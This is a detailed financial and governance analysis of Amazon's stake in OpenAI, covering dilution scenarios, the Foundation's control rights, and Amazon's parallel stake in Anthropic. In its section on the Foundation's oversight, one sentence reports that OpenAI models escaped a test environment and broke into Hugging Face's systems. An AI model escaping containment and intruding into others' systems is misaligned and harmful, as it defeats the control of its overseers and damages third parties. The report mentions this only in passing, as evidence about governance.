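Amazon's 72.7 million shares were then worth about $73.4 billion, $23.4 billion more than they cost. They were worth less if OpenAI had issued other shares since March, because the same $1.25 trillion would be divided among more shares. The table compares calculated values for three possibilities.

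| Assumption | Amazon's stake before the round | Price per share | Value of Amazon's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new shares since March | 5.87% | $1,009 | $73.4 billion |
| 5% more shares than in March | 5.59% | $961 | $69.9 billion |
| A stake of exactly 5% | 5% | $860 | $62.5 billion |

Figures in press reports put the value of Amazon's stake at $62.5 billion (5% of $1.25 trillion), but this is probably too low. It is correct only if there are about 215 million shares that OpenAI has never mentioned. A value of $70 billion to $73 billion is more realistic.

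Friar described the November price as almost 50% above March's. Ehsan calculated 46.7% and called it approximate because the basis of the March valuation was unclear. OpenAI had given the $852 billion March valuation as post-money. That is the right figure to compare with the next round's pre-money valuation, since both cover the same shares if OpenAI issued none in between. Dina's September article used the $730 billion pre-money figure. Measured from that figure, the increase would be 71%, but this counts the $122 billion that investors put in during March as a rise in the value of the older shares.

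The new shares diluted every holder that did not buy any. Amazon's percentage after the first payment is:

5.87% × $1,250 billion ÷ $1,261 billion = 5.82%

| Holder | Before the round | After $11 billion | After $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23.1% | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| The Foundation | 22.3% | 22.1% | 21.9% |
| Amazon | 5.87% | 5.82% | 5.78% |
| Buyers in the round, for their new shares | none | 0.87% | 1.57% |

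These calculated percentages assume that Microsoft, the Foundation and Amazon bought nothing. This assumption is least certain for Microsoft. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) named it as a possible participant because it had joined at least four earlier rounds. SoftBank is missing from the table because it bought an undisclosed number of shares.

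Amazon's loss of 0.05 percentage points is much smaller than the uncertainty about OpenAI's share count, so "just under 6%" is still a fair description of its stake. If Amazon had started with exactly 5%, the same sale would leave it with 4.96%, or 4.92% if OpenAI raises the full $20 billion.

### Whether the November price is a good guide

Investors in the round paid $11 billion for less than 1% of OpenAI, and the $1.25 trillion valuation applies their price to all the other shares too. Selling 1% of a company only requires finding the few investors who value it most, but selling more usually means persuading people who would pay less. Amazon's holding is valued at $73 billion, more than six times what OpenAI raised in the round, so Amazon could not count on selling it for that much.

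OpenAI's difficulty in finding the other $9 billion suggests there was little more demand at this price. A financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients had expressed interest, and that getting the round done had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. A failed round could have lowered the value of the shares those investors already owned, which gave them a reason to help that a newcomer would not have.

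Some buyers may also have wanted more than shares. Alongside the investment from Emirati funds, OpenAI was negotiating a deal that would give it an option to lease computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates. As with Amazon's purchase, this makes it harder to separate the price of the shares from the value of the other business. The new shares may have better rights than older ones too, in which case $1,009 is too high a price for a common share.

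Even so, the November price is the only recent one at which investors are known to have put new money into OpenAI. A listed company's market value is also based on trades in a small fraction of its shares, and few people reject it for that reason. The buyers also bargained, and they invested at a valuation about 11% below the $1.4 trillion OpenAI reportedly wanted and within 5% of the $1.2 trillion that investors had proposed in September. Coatue and T. Rowe Price do not sell chips or cloud computing to OpenAI, unlike Amazon and Nvidia, which supplied two-thirds of the money in March.

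The comparison with a listed company is limited. On a stock exchange, anyone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it that day, which pushes the price down. OpenAI decides when to hold a private funding round and can wait if it dislikes the offers. Most holders who would accept a lower price have no easy way to sell.

The November price is therefore good evidence that some investors would pay $1,009 for a new share, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion. By December, that valuation looked more likely to be too high than too low. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list at a lower valuation unless sentiment towards AI improved. OpenAI replied with growth figures, including that its annualised revenue rose more than 70% during the third quarter. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times the 2026 figure.

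Amazon's shares would be worth less than it paid for them only if OpenAI's value fell below about $860 billion, 32% below the post-money valuation of $1.261 trillion. This calculation uses about 1,250 million shares after the first payment.

### The planned stock market listing

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). It had expected to list that year. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of June the company was considering a delay until 2027 and Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Friar told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". In September Altman told *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". The *Financial Times* reported in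 December that the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

A listing dilutes existing shareholders when OpenAI sells new shares to raise money for itself. If existing shareholders sell their own shares to the public, the total number of shares stays the same. Amazon's as-converted percentage already accounts for the conversion of its preferred shares to common shares.

OpenAI has not announced how much it will raise. The amount could be large, since Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The next table shows Amazon's calculated stake after a listing, starting from 5.82%.

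| OpenAI's value before the new money | Amazon's stake if OpenAI raises $50 billion | Amazon's stake if OpenAI raises $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5.54% | 5.29% |
| $1.25 trillion | 5.59% | 5.39% |
| $1.5 trillion | 5.63% | 5.45% |

Raising the same amount at a lower valuation dilutes Amazon more, because OpenAI has to issue more shares. To push Amazon's stake below 5%, OpenAI would have to sell about $204 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or $163 billion at $1 trillion. Even a listing as large as Anthropic's would not be enough by itself.

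OpenAI might also sell more shares privately. The technology news site The Information expects it to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital. If OpenAI raised the full $40 billion for 2027 by selling shares at the November price, Amazon's stake would fall to 5.64% (calculated). OpenAI could also borrow, according to Radar Digital. Ordinary loans would not dilute shareholders, but notes that convert into shares would dilute them on conversion.

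### Shares for employees and acquisitions

OpenAI pays its staff partly in stock, and each 1% increase in the total number of shares reduces Amazon's stake by about 0.06 percentage points. But if the 1,239 million shares already include a pool reserved for employees, stock pay dilutes Amazon's stake only when OpenAI enlarges the pool.

Acquisitions also dilute Amazon's stake if OpenAI pays with new shares. OpenAI has already spent billions on startups, and one reason for the latest round was that the money could support more acquisitions, according to Dina's September article. A $10 billion acquisition paid for in shares at the November price would dilute Amazon by almost as much as the $11 billion payment did.

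These smaller share issues could matter if combined with a listing. If grants and acquisitions increased the total number of shares by 5%, and OpenAI then raised $100 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Amazon's stake would be 5.13%, or 5.04% at a valuation of $1 trillion (both calculated). The "about 5%" that the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 was probably too low at the time, but it could be accurate by the end of 2027.

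### The Foundation's warrant

The Foundation's warrant will not dilute anyone before late 2040. It gives the Foundation more ownership if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to the company's page about its structure. In October 2025, Taylor described the trigger only as a "valuation milestone".

The difference matters because selling shares raises a company's valuation even when the price per share stays the same. Between October 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI's valuation rose 2.5-fold, from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion, while its share price rose only about 2.1-fold, from roughly $471 to $1,009. The $471 is calculated on the assumption that OpenAI issued no other shares between the recapitalization and the March 2026 round.

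If the warrant measures the increase from that starting price, the threshold is about $4,710 a share, adjusted for any stock split. To rise tenfold in 15 years, the share price would have to grow 16.6% a year. After the first year's gains, it would need to grow a little under 12% a year from November 2026 to reach the threshold (calculated). That is demanding for a company already valued at more than $1 trillion, but plausible enough that other shareholders can't ignore it.

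But they can't tell how much the warrant would dilute their stakes. OpenAI promises the Foundation "significant additional equity", and Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody outside knows what "significant" means. Amazon's present 5.82% stake would fall to 5.53% if the new shares made up 5% of the enlarged company, and to 5.24% if they made up 10%.

The Foundation would overtake Microsoft as a shareholder if the warrant's new shares made up only about 1% to 3% of the company. The warrant would have to be much larger to satisfy Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Raising the Foundation from about 22% to 50% through new shares alone would reduce Amazon's stake to about 3.7% (calculated). There is no evidence that the warrant is anywhere near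 that size, although OpenAI says that the warrant and the existing stake position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success.

Amazon would be diluted only after its investment had grown greatly. At $4,710 a share, its holding would be worth about $342 billion, almost seven times what it paid. If the Foundation then received 10% of the enlarged company for free, Amazon's holding would lose about $34 billion in value. A sale of new shares at a fair price would not reduce the value of Amazon's holding.

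### A public fund

If a public fund were created to hold OpenAI shares on behalf of citizens, the effect on Amazon would depend on where the shares came from. Suppose the fund received 5% of the company. If OpenAI issued new shares to it for nothing, Amazon's stake would fall from 5.82% to 5.53%, and its holding would lose about $3.7 billion in value at the November price. If the fund paid the full price for new shares, Amazon's percentage would fall by the same amount, but it would lose no money. If the Foundation or another shareholder gave up existing shares instead, Amazon's stake would not change. The fund belongs in an ownership table only once OpenAI or a shareholder has made a binding commitment to provide the shares.

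## What a 5% holder can and cannot decide

Amazon's stake of just under 6% entitles it to roughly that fraction of what shareholders eventually receive, but gives it no power to choose OpenAI's directors. A share in an ordinary company carries both a claim on the company's value and a vote on who runs it, but OpenAI has largely separated the two. The Foundation, which holds about 22% of the equity, chooses all the directors and could still do so with a far smaller stake.

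### How the Foundation keeps control

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock. On 27 October 2025, the day before the recapitalization, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). Under it, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to hold a minimum percentage of the equity. The 2026 share sales therefore reduced the Foundation's claim on profits but not its control, and no investor can take control by buying more shares of other classes.

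The Foundation must also approve several other decisions in writing. The table combines the memorandum's terms with a description of the company's certificate of incorporation from *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The statement was published by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
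| Appointing OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation alone |
| Removing directors | The Foundation, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote |
| Selling the company or its material assets | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's approval |
| Changing the company's mission | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's approval |
| Creating shares that vote in director elections | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's approval, apart from some Class B common stock |
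| Stopping the release of an AI model on safety grounds | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

Shareholders can remove directors with two-thirds of the votes, though OpenAI's own description mentions only the Foundation's right to replace them "at any time". This power is hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. If every share had one vote, the Foundation would have about 22% after the November 2026 round, and its opponents would need about 86% of all the other votes to reach two-thirds (calculated). Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon together have about 42%, so they would need another 25 percentage points from employees and other investors. Amazon and the Foundation together have 28%, which is less than the one-third needed to block a removal, but the Foundation could block one with the support of either Microsoft or SoftBank.

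Even a successful vote to remove a director would change little, because the Foundation would appoint the replacement. The other shareholders also can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. Not For Private Gain still objects to this power because investors could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

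OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. OpenAI changed course while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. Delaware's review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

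Investors' most important concession is that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Amazon sells OpenAI's models through AWS and could lose revenue from a delay, but the directors may not consider that loss.

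On other matters, directors must balance shareholders' interests against the mission and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue to enforce this duty. Amazon could bring such a case alone, but most of OpenAI's smaller investors would have to combine their stakes to reach 2%. Winning would be hard because the law gives directors wide discretion in how they balance these interests.

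The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but the notice period leaves time to go to court.

A stock market listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control, because only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. But OpenAI could still rearrange its share classes before listing. Not For Private Gain (2026) asks OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing.

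### Whether the Foundation uses its power

These rights matter only if the Foundation is willing to overrule the company, and nearly the same people run both. After the recapitalization, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026, the Foundation added two more directors to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY.

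OpenAI had promised California that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, but it had not named one by Not For Private Gain's September update. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, and made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. The memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, so one could argue that OpenAI should have moved an existing director off that board. But Christiano's appointment serves the same purpose, and he may be more independent than someone who had spent a year on both boards.

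Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 provides some evidence that it has. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted.

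That testimony is inconclusive because the reasons for the delays and their length are not public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the committee knew of earlier warning signs, and no sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

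The Foundation's powers also protect OpenAI's management from its investors. In early 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain argues that if most directors are loyal primarily to the company, those rights mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

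Firing the chief executive also became harder in October 2025. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that it now requires a vote of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, whereas it used to require only a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. If no director has left, two-thirds means six of eight (calculated). The report relies on court documents from an expert witness for Musk, who had an interest in portraying the nonprofit as weak. The Foundation could in principle replace directors who refused to act, though its own board has mostly the same members.

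### The Musk lawsuit

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. The case mattered to Amazon because Amazon's shares are in OpenAI Group, the company that emerged from the recapitalization. An order reversing the recapitalization could have forced OpenAI to renegotiate every investor's stake.

Not For Private Gain found in September 2026, four months after the trial, that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and could still appoint and remove directors. Investors put another $11 billion into OpenAI in November. The attorneys general's approval had not protected OpenAI from Musk's claims, because California's memorandum expressly leaves other lawsuits unaffected.

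### What is known about Amazon's rights

Amazon has not disclosed whether its Series C shares carry voting rights. If Series C-NV is nonvoting, as its name suggests, Amazon's shares probably do carry votes on some matters. Amazon almost certainly can't vote for directors, because only the Foundation can elect them. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, someone else would have to elect the board, and any dormant voting rights in other shares could become important.

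Amazon's vote may already matter if OpenAI proposes a charter amendment that would worsen the rights of Amazon's shares. Delaware law generally lets the holders of a class or series vote separately on such an amendment, even if their shares are otherwise nonvoting. If everyone in the March 2026 round bought the same series, Amazon owns about 41% of it. To block the amendment, Amazon would need the support of holders with roughly another 9%, which either SoftBank or Nvidia could provide with about 25% each (all percentages are calculated). If some investors hold Series C-NV and vote separately, Amazon's share of the Series C vote is larger. The separate vote would not normally stop OpenAI from creating new shares that rank ahead of Series C.

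None of the directors OpenAI has named works for Amazon. The two known observers on OpenAI Group's board, Kolter and Christiano, are Foundation directors. Amazon could have an undisclosed right to send its own observer. That right would probably be in the Investment Letter, which Amazon did not attach to its 8-K, or in the "IRA", most likely an investors' rights agreement. Neither document is public. Investors' rights agreements usually entitle large investors to regular financial statements, so Amazon probably sees OpenAI's accounts. Whether it can veto any of OpenAI's decisions is unknown.

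The Investment Letter also puts obligations on Amazon. Amazon's commitment letter made compliance with one section of the Investment Letter a condition of buying the later shares, but did not describe the section's requirements. That section might restrict how Amazon uses OpenAI's confidential information or whether Amazon can buy more shares, but that is a guess.

Amazon lost its right to advance notice of a listing when it paid in full, because that right lasted only while it still had commitment shares to buy. The commitment letter also classes the Foundation as an affiliate of OpenAI Group, a term for companies under common control. Under the letter, Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon do not become affiliates by investing. This definition applies only within the letter, but it is consistent with the other evidence that none of these investors controls OpenAI.

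Amazon's accounts are a weaker clue to its influence. The equity method applies to investors that have significant influence and hold common stock or shares that closely resemble it. Amazon doesn't use the method for OpenAI, but this may be because of its preferred rights or because it lacks significant influence.

### Microsoft's influence through contracts

Microsoft owns about four times as much of OpenAI as Amazon does, and it can't appoint directors either. It had a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board for several months but gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

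Microsoft's contracts have given it more power over OpenAI than its shares have. Under the October 2025 terms, it kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to Fortune (2025). That is almost twice the $138 billion in OpenAI's AWS agreements. The companies changed their contract in April 2026, so the October terms don't fully describe Microsoft's present rights.

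In the dispute over OpenAI's partnership with AWS, Microsoft's contract gave it possible grounds to sue OpenAI, but its 27% stake alone could not have stopped the deal. Amazon also has contracts with OpenAI, including one for customised models, but it has not announced any right to OpenAI's research methods.

### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon owns a larger share of OpenAI's rival Anthropic than of OpenAI. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6%, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon had paid about $18 billion for that stake, which was worth more than twice as much as its OpenAI shares at the November price.

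The $18 billion matches the $8 billion Amazon invested in Anthropic before 2026 plus the $10 billion of preferred shares in Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon promised in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion on top of the original $8 billion, for a possible total of $33 billion. If the $10 billion counts towards that promise, Amazon could still invest up to $15 billion (calculated).

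Amazon has no ordinary vote at Anthropic because its shares are Class N, a nonvoting stock mostly for business partners. (At OpenAI, by contrast, Class N is the stock that gives the Foundation control.) According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and a company set up by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon's shares would generally gain votes only if it sold them to an unrelated buyer.

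Amazon could own up to 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes into shares. It can convert them only while its stake is 12% or less, and it chose not to waive that limit for the listing, according to Lichtenberg.

Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic give it mixed incentives. If $1 billion of market value moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would lose about $58 million on its OpenAI stake and gain $146 million on its Anthropic stake, for a net gain of about $88 million (calculated). A customer's choice between the two companies doesn't shift value dollar for dollar, and AWS can earn money from either. But an investor with these holdings would not always want what is best for OpenAI, which is one reason OpenAI might hesitate to give Amazon a board seat or detailed product plans. US antitrust law also generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies.

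### What competition authorities have said

Competition authorities have examined earlier investments of this type and have so far mostly left them alone. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about those developers. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair but no longer speaks for the agency, said in November 2026 that the Anthropic stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg.

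The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the legal tests. That reason may not hold for a company now worth $1.5 trillion. In March 2025, the CMA found that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, and that Microsoft's position had not changed enough to count as a merger. The European Commission had similarly said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

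These decisions all came before Amazon invested in OpenAI, but they suggest that a stake of under 6% would be unlikely to count as a merger by itself. Under its guidance, the CMA may examine holdings of 15% or more, and smaller ones only exceptionally. Newsquawk notes that nonvoting shares have also helped investors stay outside formal merger review. But the FTC staff were concerned about information and dependence on a supplier, and neither requires a large stake or a vote.

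### Whether a supplier's influence exceeds its stake

Anthropic's listing documents support unusually directly the view that cloud companies gain influence beyond their shareholdings. Anthropic warned that its cloud partners may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in, and that they can see its prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue between January and September 2026 from sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Companies list even unlikely risks in these documents, so the warnings don't prove that Amazon has done any of this.

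The same concerns apply to OpenAI, though perhaps less strongly. AWS sells OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's and Amazon's own, so it can learn which customers use them and how much they pay. It also decides, within the limits of its contracts, which customers get scarce capacity first. A computing shortage could affect OpenAI's plans more than any shareholder vote. Lee interprets the investment as Amazon trading capital for computing demand, which would explain why Amazon accepted so few visible governance rights.

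But OpenAI is harder to pressure because it can move work between AWS and Azure, and its commitment to Azure is the larger of the two. AWS also depends on OpenAI to fill the data centres and buy the chips it has planned for, and OpenAI can sue if AWS fails to deliver what it promised. Because the Foundation has the right to appoint the board, Amazon cannot turn commercial pressure into formal control.

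These replies are convincing about control but less so about everyday influence. The Foundation's rights don't help OpenAI if it can't get enough computing power, and having several suppliers helps only if they have spare capacity. Until July 2026, a dispute over the companies' commercial agreements might have held up billions of dollars in payments for shares. OpenAI now has that money, so Amazon has lost one source of leverage. But OpenAI's dependence on AWS could still grow as it adopts Trainium, because moving software to another type of AI chip takes time and engineering work.
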